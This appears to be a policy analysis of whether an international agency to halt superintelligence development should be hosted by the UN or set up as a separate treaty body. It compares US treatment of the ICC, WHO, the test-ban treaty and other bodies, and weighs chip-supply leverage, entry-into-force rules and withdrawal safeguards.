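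In 2020 the first Trump administration imposed sanctions on the Court's prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, and a senior colleague over an investigation that covered American forces in Afghanistan. Biden lifted them in April 2021. The Court has since closed the investigation of American personnel, according to Outlook India's *US Imposes Sanctions On ICC* (2026).

### Sanctions on judges, then on the Court

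Trump signed a new sanctions order on February 6, 2025. National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* (2026) explains that the order protects Americans and citizens of allies such as Israel that have not accepted the Court's jurisdiction. The Court had issued arrest warrants for Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and his former defense minister over the war in Gaza.

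The administration first sanctioned the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, then judges and deputy prosecutors in several rounds. It sanctioned some judges for particular rulings. When Secretary of State Marco Rubio sanctioned two of them in December 2025, he cited their votes against an Israeli appeal three days earlier, as Common Dreams' *ICC Slams New US Sanctions on Judges as 'Flagrant Attack'* (2025) reports. By August 2026 the sanctions list included the Court's president, Tomoko Akane of Japan, and nine of its 18 judges, according to AP's *ICC slams US decision to sanction the court's president* (2026). A government could likewise sanction members of a halt agency's council for voting for an inspection.

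In July 2026 the State Department announced a campaign to "dismantle" the Court. It included visa bans, financial pressure and efforts to persuade members to withdraw their support, according to the Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *CICC Statement / Defending Justice* (2026). On October 9 the United States sanctioned the whole institution. Rubio said, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC."

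The October decision froze any property the Court had under American control and barred Americans from sending it money, goods or services without a license. The Treasury issued four licenses the same day. The broadest lets members pay their dues, and lets the Court pay salaries and rent, until April 7, 2027. The others cover software, pensions and detainees. The Court has been on the American sanctions list since October, though some news reports say the sanctions begin in April because the broadest license ends then. Rubio said the delay gave the Court's members time to negotiate, while Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) calls it an ultimatum.

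The United States had never paid dues to the Court, so it could not pressure the Court by withholding them, as it has with the UN and the WHO. It used sanctions instead, which work through companies. A bank in Europe that handles the Court's money risks losing access to the American banking system, even if it has broken no European law.

### Credit cards, email and salaries

The sanctions first affected officials' personal lives. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, lost her credit cards, and Amazon's voice assistant stopped responding to her. Khan lost access to his Microsoft email account in May 2025, although Microsoft has denied suspending its services to the Court as a whole. Sanctioned officials and their families also cannot enter the United States. In September 2026 the Court's members moved their annual assembly from New York to The Hague, citing the sanctions and visa restrictions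 on other participants.

Companies outside the United States have also been cautious. ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the Court, even though the Court is in the Netherlands and the Dutch government supports it, according to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026).

The Court had more than a year and a half to prepare for the October sanctions. It replaced Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source German package, found other arrangements for banking and health insurance, and paid staff months in advance. Deputy prosecutor Nazhat Shameem Khan said this work had protected the Court from the effects of future sanctions (Reuters, *ICC deputy prosecutor says court insulated against US sanctions*).

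Replacing the Court's American software is fairly cheap. The Court's draft budget for 2027 sets aside just over €1 million to keep its information systems running and move them to non-American services, according to another CNews article, *Больше никакой Америки. Международный уголовный суд полностью отказывается от ИТ-сервисов из США* (2026). The Court may also draw on a €10 million contingency fund. Its banking services are harder to replace. Diplomats were considering asking the European Central Bank to handle the Court's money and wanted a solution by mid-February 2027, according to Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* (2026). Japan, the largest contributor, paid its dues early.

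The European Union has a "blocking statute" that can forbid European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions. The Dutch foreign minister called it the "nuclear option" in October, and at the end of November supporters of the Court were still asking the EU to use it. It may help less than they hope. When the EU used it in 2018 to protect trade with Iran, many large European companies left Iran anyway because the American market was worth more to them.

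A halt agency would find it harder to replace American suppliers than the Court has. The ISIA would need advanced chips to re-run declared computations, and it would have to keep buying new ones as companies upgraded theirs. The best chips are mostly American designs. If the agency expected sanctions, it would have to buy spare hardware early and keep its money outside the dollar system.

### What still works

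The Court's judicial work has continued. Akane told the assembly on November 30, 2026, that proceedings had advanced at every stage, from investigations to appeals and reparations. This is the Court's own assessment, but the opening of Rodrigo Duterte's trial that day is consistent with it. Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, denies the charges, which concern killings in his campaign against drugs.

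Work in the field has suffered more. A project to give victims medical care is more than a year late because a partner organization withdrew over the sanctions, according to Naharnet's *Under sanctions from Washington, International Criminal Court holds its annual meeting* (2026). Payments to other victims are also delayed.

The Court has no police, so it has always depended on governments to arrest suspects. The Philippines left the Court in 2019, but it arrested Duterte in March 2025 and sent him to The Hague after his family fell out with the new president. The Court could still try him because it keeps jurisdiction over crimes committed while a country was a member. Mongolia hosted Vladimir Putin in 2024 and Hungary hosted Netanyahu in 2025 without arresting them, though both countries were members and had a legal duty to do so.

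The Court's members disagree about what to do next. Eight American allies, including Germany, Japan and Britain, condemned the October sanctions, but diplomats have discussed limiting the Court's power over sitting heads of state or exempting troops on international missions. Amending the statute takes a two-thirds vote followed by ratifications, and Infokava cites one estimate that the vote could not happen before December 2027. The members therefore could not formally change the Court's jurisdiction by the American deadline, even if they all agreed.

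Seven countries announced within a year that they were leaving the Court, and Chad cited the United States as a reason. American pressure does not explain all the departures, since Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced theirs in 2025, before the campaign to dismantle the Court began. The Court still has 125 members.

Russia and China also dislike the Court. In November, Trump, Putin and Xi adopted a declaration that such bodies should not "abuse their jurisdiction", Human Rights Watch reports. A halt would work only if Washington and Beijing both accepted inspections, so their declaration is a poor sign for any agency that claims power over countries that have not joined. The ISIA draft allows much more than the Court claims, including air strikes on AI facilities in such countries.

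### The 44 states

The test-ban treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. Governments negotiated it in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where every member had to agree. The talks ended in August 1996 without consensus because India objected. *30 years later* (2026), published by IPPNW, a doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons, recounts how supporters then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote on September 10.

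The Assembly could adopt the text over India's objection, but it could not make India join. An annex to the treaty names 44 states that had nuclear weapons or reactors, and all of them must ratify before the treaty takes effect. The negotiators chose this rule because some nuclear powers did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel stayed free to test.

By September 2026, 188 states had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). That is about three times the number of ratifications that brought the Rome Statute into force. But the test ban can't enter into force until 44 specific states ratify it, and nine of them have not done so or have withdrawn their ratification. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, India, Pakistan and North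 Korea have not signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

The rule is hard to satisfy even if every state is likely to ratify. If each of the 44 states had a 95% chance of ratifying and decided independently, the chance that all of them would ratify would be about 10% (0.95^44). At 98% each, it would still be only 41%. In practice, governments watch one another, which has often made ratification harder. China has waited for the United States to ratify, and Pakistan has waited for India.

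The US Senate rejected the test ban treaty in October 1999, with 48 votes in favor and 51 against. Approval needed 67. Opponents doubted that anyone could detect small secret tests and worried that American weapons would become unreliable without testing. No later president has asked the Senate to vote again. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, saying it was matching the American position. Russian officials blame the United States for the treaty's failure, but Russia's revocation added one more country that must ratify before the treaty can enter into force.

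### A network without a treaty in force

In November 1996, without waiting for the 44 states to ratify, the signatories set up a preparatory commission in Vienna to build the treaty's monitoring system. The planned system has 321 stations and 16 laboratories around the world, more than 300 of which are already certified. Some stations record shock waves in the ground, the oceans or the air, and others collect radioactive particles and gases that escape from an explosion.

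The commission costs around $130 million a year, which signatories share on a scale based on the UN's. The United States owes a little over a fifth, and in the years before 2025 it generally provided about $30 million a year. It also hosts more than 30 monitoring stations. The George W. Bush administration refused to pay for preparations for on-site inspections but continued to support the monitoring network, which gave Washington information about other countries' tests.

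The network has detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea declared. Its head, Robert Floyd, says it can detect explosions anywhere that are equal to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. This is a good answer to some of the doubts senators raised in 1999, but not to doubts about very small tests.

In February 2026 the State Department's DiNanno accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on June 22, 2020. He said that China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons and had used a method that muffles shock waves. Floyd replied that the network had found nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day (Hansler and Atwood, 2026, *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*). Both men could be right, because the network might miss an explosion that small.

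On-site inspections might settle whether the US accusation is true. The treaty allows them if 30 of the 51 members of its executive council agree, but only once it is in force. By not ratifying the treaty, the United States has helped keep it from entering into force, which leaves the best means of checking the accusation unavailable.

### Trump and nuclear testing

The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992. On October 30, 2025, Trump said he had told the Defense Department to start testing "on an equal basis" with Russia and China. He accused both countries of testing in secret, which they deny. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. In February DiNanno suggested that China's alleged tests had prompted Trump's order.

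Russia's deputy foreign minister said his country would resume nuclear testing only if the United States did so first, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reported that in early September 2026 UN officials still described a return to testing as a possibility.

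Countries carried out about 2,000 nuclear tests before the test ban treaty and fewer than a dozen in the 30 years since. The treaty probably helped, because it made testing shameful and hard to hide. But the great powers had learned a lot from earlier tests and could maintain their weapons using computer models, so they gave up relatively little by stopping. AI companies would give up much more under a halt, since they expect to earn large sums from models they have not yet trained.

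### Who can block a treaty

Other treaties have used conditions between these two extremes.

| Treaty | Condition for taking effect | Could the United States alone block it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome Statute (1998) | Any 60 states | No | In force in 2002 without the United States |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Any 65 states | No | In force in 1997, four days after the United States ratified |
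| Kyoto Protocol on climate change (1997) | 55 states, including industrialized countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | No | In force in 2005 without the United States |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 others | Yes | In force in 1970; China and France joined in 1992 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | 44 named states | Yes | Not in force |

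The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best argument for a low threshold. Once 65 states had ratified it, the Senate knew the treaty would take effect on April 29, 1997, with or without American ratification. If the United States had stayed out, it would have lost its say in the new inspectorate, and American chemical companies would have faced trade restrictions. The Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect, though the United States had already decided to give up most of its chemical weapons.

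### Both rules applied to a halt

The ISIA draft has no entry-into-force condition, so its drafters would have to choose one. Under the Rome Statute's rule, any 60 countries could start a halt agency. It could quickly hire inspectors, register chips and examine data centers in member countries. But those 60 could easily include no country capable of building superintelligence. The Court can do useful work without the United States because a trial in The Hague still helps victims in the Philippines, but a halt among countries with few advanced chips would hardly slow the leading developers.

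The agency would have more influence if its founders included Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which could refuse to supply chips and chip-making machines to countries outside the treaty. Washington would probably respond at least as harshly as it did to the Court, since a refusal would hurt American companies immediately. Japan is the Court's largest contributor and the Netherlands is its host. Both defended it in public, but the Dutch prime minister was also looking for proposals that might satisfy Washington. Both countries would have more to lose in a dispute over chips than in the one over the Court.

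The test-ban rule would name the countries essential to the halt. Only the United States and China are clearly essential now, so the list could be much shorter than 44. Neither government would have to stop first. China could ratify without being bound until the United States did too, and the Senate could approve the treaty knowing that China was not free to race ahead. MIRI's coalition has the same advantage.

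The drawback is that 34 senators could keep the treaty from taking effect anywhere. A condition based on computing power, modeled on the Kyoto Protocol's share of emissions, would have much the same result. If a treaty required ratification by countries with 55% of the world's AI computing power and the United States had more than 45%, the treaty could not take effect without American ratification.

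Waiting for ratification would also be far more dangerous than it has been for the test ban. Voluntary moratoriums have kept nuclear testing rare for decades, but no such moratorium exists on large training runs. A preparatory commission could train inspectors and build a chip register while governments argued over ratification, but it could not learn much about a country that refused access, because monitoring stations abroad cannot detect a training run the way they detect a nuclear explosion.

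A treaty could combine the two rules by taking effect in stages. Chip registers, incident reports and inspections could begin once 30 or 40 countries had ratified, while the limits on training would take effect only after the United States and China had ratified. The early members would gain a working inspectorate without giving non-members a lead in AI, and Washington would have less to attack because the agency would claim no authority over American companies. But until the limits took effect, every developer could keep training larger models.

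## What the cases show about a halt agency inside or outside the UN

The table sets out how Washington treated each body or agreement and what happened to its work.

| Body or agreement | Placement | American action | Money lost | Work that continued | Work that failed or shrank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN core work | The UN itself | Stayed, paid late | $4.26 billion owed on September 30, 2026 | Assembly votes, budgets, new investigations | More than 3,000 posts abolished |
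| Scientific panel on AI | UN organ | Voted against appointing its members | None directly | Published its first brief | None so far, but it never had inspectors |
| WHO | Specialized agency | Left in January 2026, though the WHO has not accepted this | About 18% of its funding | Pandemic treaty, technical guidance | American disease data, about a quarter of staff |
| UNESCO | Specialized agency | Left twice, stopped paying in 2011, leaves again on December 31, 2026 | 22% of dues | Principles for AI | Programs that relied on the core budget |
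| Climate convention | Treaty with a UN-linked secretariat | Gave notice in February 2026 | American funding | Annual conferences | American emissions reports |
| IAEA | Treaty organization outside the UN | Stayed, often paid late | Part of the €124.2 million that members owed in May 2026 | Inspections in most countries | Access in Iran, mainly because of Iran |
| OPCW | Treaty organization outside the UN | Stayed, withheld most of its 2026 dues | About €13.6 million unpaid in October | Inspections until the end of November 2026 | Operational work from December 1 |
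| New START | Two-country treaty without an agency | Let it expire without a replacement | None | Satellite monitoring | Inspections and data exchange, then the limits |
| International Criminal Court | Treaty organization outside the UN | Never ratified, imposed sanctions | No American dues to lose | Investigations and trials | Aid to victims, some banking and software |
| Test-ban commission | Treaty organization outside the UN | Never ratified, but paid dues | Little before 2025 | Monitoring network | On-site inspections, which never began |

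### Which work needs Washington's consent

A halt agency would have to set rules, gather information, inspect data centers and enforce the ban. An absent United States could prevent some but not all of this work.

Other governments can agree on rules without the United States. UNESCO's members adopted their AI principles when the United States was not a member, and the WHO's members adopted a pandemic treaty while it was withdrawing, though neither text binds the United States.

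An agency can also gather some information without a country's consent. The test-ban network records explosions from stations outside the country, satellites can photograph large data centers, and customs records show where chips go. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of research on who has computing power, includes an estimate that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. An estimate that broad is useful to an intelligence analyst but far too imprecise for a treaty that requires governments to declare any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents.

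Inspections require a government's consent. A government can give it years in advance by joining a treaty, but it can also later refuse to admit inspectors. Iran kept IAEA inspectors away from its bombed nuclear sites while its safeguards agreement still obliged it to let them in.

Other governments can carry out enforcement without the target's consent, but they have to be willing to do it. The United States could veto UN sanctions against itself, but not a decision by other countries to stop trading with American AI companies. They could make that decision whether or not the halt agency was part of the UN.

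### Inside the UN without Washington

A UN-hosted agency could therefore do some work without the United States. A majority in the General Assembly could create a body that writes standards for training AI, keeps a register of the chips that governments declare, and inspects data centers in countries that invite it. The UN's scientific panel on AI is already at work despite American objections. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the UN's AI forum is also moving ahead, with a second session to come.

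UN status would give the agency some legal protection that the Criminal Court lacks. The United States has joined the 1946 convention that shields the UN's property and accounts from seizure, so freezing a UN organ's bank accounts would break that treaty, whereas its sanctions on the Court broke no treaty it had joined. Individuals connected with the UN are still not safe, since Washington sanctioned Francesca Albanese, a UN human rights expert, in July 2025.

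The agency could inspect only willing countries, and the United States would not be one of them. The agency could still train inspectors and test their methods so that they were ready if American policy changed. Until then, American companies could keep training larger models.

### Outside the UN

A separate treaty organization could collect its own dues, write stricter rules about late payment, and let Taiwan take part. These advantages would do little to reduce American hostility. By the administration's count, more than half of the bodies it ordered the United States to leave in January 2026 were outside the UN, and no UN body has faced sanctions as broad as those on the International Criminal Court, which is also outside the UN. In his September speech to the Security Council, Michael Kratsios warned against global governance "in this forum and in others", according to Yeni Şafak's *US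 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*. He also said there was no reason to pause the development of frontier AI. He objects to the halt as well as to the UN, so placing the agency outside the UN would not remove his objection.

An agency outside the UN would probably have steadier finances and decide faster, but it would have no better access to American data centers and would be easier for Washington to sanction.

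### Who has the computing power

Access matters so much because most of the world's AI computing power is in one country. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72% of it has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, leaving about 18% for all other countries.

Ownership is just as concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their computing power from cloud providers. With Washington's consent, inspectors could therefore watch much of the world's frontier training by visiting the data centers of a few companies.

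The count of AI models is less lopsided. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites South Korean government figures showing 59 notable models for the United States in 2025, 35 for China and eight for South Korea. The list includes models well behind the frontier, so computing power is the better measure for a treaty that limits the size of training runs.

These figures support the claim that no agency, inside or outside the UN, could halt AI while Washington refuses to join. If every other country joined, inspectors would see only about 28% of the world's AI computing power. If China also stayed out, they would see 18%. The main way around this would be to cut off the supply of new chips to the United States.

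### Using the chip supply against Washington

American companies design most AI chips but depend on other countries to make them. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), almost all the computing power behind notable AI models comes from a single chip foundry in Taiwan. That foundry, TSMC, needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the tiny circuits on its chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. MIRI notes that South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory. Japan is an important supplier of silicon wafers, chemicals and production equipment.

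These four places could in theory stop the growth of American computing power. *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence*, an essay in the online magazine Persuasion, argues that such a narrow supply chain makes an international ban possible to monitor and enforce. The argument is sound if the countries in the chain want the ban and the United States accepts it, but an embargo against the United States has several weaknesses.

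An embargo would not affect the chips already in American data centers. A cluster of 100,000 H100s can perform about 1e20 operations per second at full speed, so it would reach the prohibited 1e24 FLOP in less than three hours. American companies have far more chips than they need to break the treaty's limits.

The embargo would have more effect on future training runs. Stanford HAI estimates that the computing power behind notable models grows about 3.3 times a year. If American computing power would otherwise grow at that rate, two years without new chips would leave it at less than a tenth of the expected level. But better methods could make up for much of the loss. If developers kept cutting the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, their old chips could do the work of nine times as many after two years. Chips also wear out, so the embargo would eventually reduce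 what American companies could do, though perhaps too late to prevent superintelligence.

Existing factories are a further difficulty because TSMC also makes advanced chips in Arizona, where Washington could stop it from closing the plant. The plant would still need foreign machines, spare parts and materials, so it could not replace Taiwan for long. But it would give the United States some new chips while the suppliers were under pressure to give in.

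### How Washington would probably respond

The countries in the chip supply chain depend heavily on the United States. Taiwan buys most of its weapons from it, and Japan and South Korea host American troops. Taiwan would be the most important member of an embargo, but it would also have the most to fear from angering the United States, because it relies on American help to deter a Chinese attack.

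The administration is already trying to keep these countries in its own group. Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply of minerals, chips and computing power for AI, has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union. According to The Jerusalem Post, Reuters reported in August 2026 on a draft State Department letter warning that members could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Lazarus (2026) writes in *The US government wants allies to pick a side in the AI race* that the draft was addressed to the 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI, including Japan, Australia and South Korea.

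The letter was a response to China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which Kazakhstan had joined while also signing up to Pax Silica. But the letter does not name China, and Brookings points out that its wording could cover projects unrelated to China. A coalition that denied chips to American companies would clearly conflict with Pax Silica. Reuters could not determine whether the State Department would send the letter, so it is better evidence of what some officials wanted than of what the government had decided.

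Brookings expects Washington to react even to a much milder project, in which Europe, Japan and South Korea would work together on industrial AI. Washington could attach conditions to the sale of advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, use security ties to discourage countries from joining, or put tariffs on semiconductors. American export rules also cover some chip-making equipment built abroad with American technology, which would let Washington obstruct ASML's business with other customers.

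The United States can quickly cut off access to AI. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order. Noetra, Japan's main project to build AI for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. American retaliation could therefore hurt the coalition's AI industry within days, while an embargo might take years to hold back the American one.

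A coalition could spread these costs among its members, but Washington could offer each member a separate deal and would need to persuade only Taiwan or the Netherlands to resume supplies. An embargo is the most promising way to slow American AI without Washington's agreement, but it would probably fail unless the suppliers feared superintelligence more than losing the United States as an ally.

China would also be a problem for the coalition. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States, and that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. An embargo against both countries could therefore hurt China more and widen the American lead. If the coalition exempted China, the United States would see that as siding with China.

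### The budget and the data centers

American money would be much easier to replace than American data centers. Suppose a halt agency cost $500 million a year and used the UN's scale of dues. The United States would owe 22%, or $110 million. If it left and the budget stayed the same, the other members' total dues would rise by about 28%, from $390 million to $500 million. China's dues would rise from $100 million to about $128 million, and Japan's from $34.5 million to about $44 million.

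The other members could afford to replace the American contribution. Brookings expects five American technology companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, or $110 million about every 80 minutes. The members might still refuse to pay more, since no country replaced the American money at the WHO. The agency might then have to lay off inspectors, but a few determined governments could prevent that by covering the shortfall.

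If the members doubled the budget to $1 billion, the agency could buy more satellite images, trace more chips and protect more whistleblowers. This would help it estimate how much computing power the United States had, and might reveal a very large training run if an employee reported it. But no increase in dues would let inspectors into a data center in Texas, and the agency still couldn't order an American company to stop.

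If China responded to an American exit by also turning inspectors away, the agency would lose only 22% of its budget but access to 82% of the world's computing power.

### Four American positions

The effect of UN placement depends on what Washington wants. The table assumes that the agency's other members stay the same.

| Washington's position | Agency hosted by the UN | Treaty organization outside the UN |
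|---|---|---|
| Hostile | Inspects willing countries. Washington vetoes Security Council action and withholds dues from the UN as a whole. | Inspects willing countries. Washington sanctions its officials, banks and suppliers. |
| Absent but tolerant | Sets standards and inspects members, but suffers in every UN cash shortage. | Sets standards and inspects members with steadier funding. |
| Founding member | The Security Council could order inspections in every country if China also agreed. | Inspectors enter American sites under the treaty. Countries that have not joined stay outside. |
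| Member that later leaves | Washington can quit a UN organ at once, but cannot cancel a Security Council order alone. | Washington must give notice and may have to surrender its chips. |

Washington's present policy is closest to hostility, and under hostility a UN-hosted agency and a separate one would have almost the same reach. The UN-hosted agency would be harder for Washington to sanction than the separate one, but easier to deprive of funds.

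In the near future, the United States is more likely to tolerate a halt agency than to join one. The test-ban network has worked for decades without American ratification of the treaty because the United States valued its data, paid its dues and hosted its stations. A halt agency might get similar treatment if it concentrated on AI projects in other countries, but that focus would help the United States keep its lead, which could drive China away.

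If the United States helped to found the agency and China supported it, the UN Security Council could order every country to admit inspectors without having to persuade dozens of parliaments. A separate treaty could not do this. But the American and Chinese governments might still prefer a treaty between themselves, because France, Russia and Britain could veto the terms of a Council order.

The Security Council would also have an advantage if a later president wanted to leave. If the Council ordered inspections without an end date, ending them would take a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto. In the 1990s, the United States and Britain used this rule to keep UN sanctions on Iraq after other members wanted to lift them. China could do the same to keep the United States legally bound to admit AI inspectors. But the United States could turn the inspectors away and veto any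 punishment, and it would probably insist on an end date before agreeing to the order.

A treaty organization would instead rely on its exit terms. The ISIA draft requires a departing country to give up its large chip clusters during its year of notice. The halt would survive a US departure if the United States complied. If it refused, the agency would be in the same position as if the United States had never joined, except that its inspectors would know where the chips had been.

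### Safeguards

Separate dues and a large reserve would keep the inspectors employed through a dispute. For the $500 million agency, a reserve covering a four-year presidential term would be $440 million, with about $97 million coming from the United States. The reserve would be worth collecting because a future president could reopen American data centers to experienced inspectors instead of waiting for the agency to recruit new ones. But it wouldn't help inspectors enter those data centers during the dispute.

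A long notice period kept the United States in the WHO in 2021. If a halt treaty required more than four years' notice, no president could complete an exit within a single term. But the United States stopped working with the WHO and the climate convention long before its notice periods ended. Long notice therefore protects membership better than it protects inspections, and it could make the Senate less willing to approve the treaty.

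If the treaty could take effect only after both the United States and China ratified it, neither would have to halt alone at the start. But that requirement would not protect anyone if one of them later withdrew. The treaty could let the limits lapse if either country left, which would reassure the other but allow a single withdrawal to end the halt. If the limits instead stayed in force after an American withdrawal, China would still be bound by them while American companies trained whatever they liked, so China would probably demand the lapse clause.

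Duties that continue after a country withdraws are, in principle, the most useful safeguard because they cover the chips. But the departing government has to carry them out. The United States' right to leave the WHO came with a clear financial condition, and it did not pay. A president who had decided to resume AI development seems unlikely to ship the necessary hardware abroad.

A safeguard controlled by other countries would not depend on that president's honesty. The research group Forethought has discussed a drastic example for a different kind of deal, in which American allies would keep supplying chips in return for access to frontier AI. To stop Washington from breaking the deal, allies could demand "kill switches" that let them destroy American data centers. A halt treaty could use the same idea, but few American presidents would give foreign governments that power. A milder version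 would keep essential spare parts or chip-making machines abroad. This would slow a country that left the treaty, but it would not disable the chips the country already had.

### The arguments for each placement

The main published argument for putting the agency inside the UN is legitimacy. At the launch of China's AI organization in July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He wanted every nation to have a say. This is a good argument about fairness, since a superintelligence could kill people in countries that had no part in building it. A halt would also restrict technology that poorer countries hope to use, and they might be more willing to accept limits they had helped to write.

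But most of those countries have little of the hardware that inspectors need to see. Even if all of them voted for a halt, American companies could ignore it. Guterres was also speaking at the founding of a body outside the UN with only 29 members, so even he did not treat the UN as the only legitimate place for cooperation.

Wide membership also leaves the agency fewer countries to monitor from outside. MIRI warns that companies could move banned research to countries outside an agreement, where even a few expert researchers could give a new program a large advantage. Wide membership will matter more as training methods improve and dangerous projects need fewer chips, but for now the participation of two countries matters much more than that of the other 191 UN members.

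Some supporters of a UN role also point out that China, which any halt needs, has called for the UN to lead. But China has also created its own AI organization in Shanghai, which Xi Jinping described as an answer to the call of the Global South, Xinhua reported. China may care more about including many developing countries than about whether the UN hosts the agency. Its government has not promised to admit inspectors in either case.

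The case for a smaller coalition starts from the view that neither superpower will stop by itself. Alex Capri argues in Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* that the job of building international safety rules now falls to countries in Europe, Canada, Australia and parts of Asia. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, which the user Eva B posted on the forum LessWrong, gives a more detailed plan. A binding agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. Members would then restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and refuse to buy AI services from them. Penalties would grow as an outsider crossed agreed limits, ending in full economic isolation. Members would act together so that no single country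 would face all the retaliation.

The population condition is hard to meet. The European Union, Britain, Japan and South Korea produce about a quarter of the world's output but have less than a tenth of its people, so they would need India or several other very populous countries to join them. Most of those countries have little leverage over chips. But the two conditions would at least prevent a few rich countries from starting a trade war without wider support.

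The plan's supporters believe membership would become more attractive as the coalition grew, until each superpower had a reason to join before the other. They admit that isolation may fail if a superpower thinks superintelligence is close, because it might accept enormous losses for a chance at permanent dominance. The plan would then allow members to claim a right of self-defense. Claiming that right would mean threatening military action against the United States or China, which no group of middle powers could do safely.

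*Challenges to Chokepoints* objects more simply that nobody has tested how much influence middle powers gain from controlling part of the AI supply chain. In the best-known negotiation over ASML, between 2022 and 2024, the United States demanded that the Netherlands restrict sales to China. The Dutch government restricted them, so in that case ASML's strength served American policy. Brookings goes further and advises Europe, Japan and South Korea not to use their position to apply pressure at all, because doing so would provoke the confrontation they should be trying to avoid.

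Chatham House has also recommended that middle powers specialize in part of the supply chain to gain influence. But a supplier could use its influence over American policy to ask for cheap access to the best models, as Forethought suggests, rather than a halt. Its government might reasonably prefer that bargain, since it would bring immediate benefits and preserve its alliance with the United States. Most countries would support a halt only if they believed superintelligence would be disastrous no matter who controlled it.

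Scher and colleagues argue for starting with the United States and China, which could then bring in other countries by offering access to AI infrastructure or, if necessary, imposing sanctions. Countries with significant power over AI development could later join the ruling council. This design best fits the distribution of computing power, since the two countries together have about 82% of the total.

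A halt agency would also require cooperation between governments that distrust each other. MIRI's *The Coalition* addresses this with examples of enemies who joined forces, including the Allies in the Second World War and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists against Japan. But the Soviet Union joined the fight against Germany only after Germany invaded it, and the Chinese civil war resumed soon after Japan's defeat. Governments in these cases were responding to an attack that had already begun. With superintelligence, they would have to act before the worst happened, while many officials still doubted that it would.

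A US–China agreement would also give the rest of the world little say and would end if either country withdrew. The middle-power plan could give other countries more influence, because it is meant to work alongside MIRI's inspection rules and push the superpowers to accept them. Other governments could prepare export controls and train inspectors while Washington and Beijing negotiated. They would have to avoid giving the White House the impression that the coalition was aimed at American companies, which would be difficult while those companies had most of the chips.
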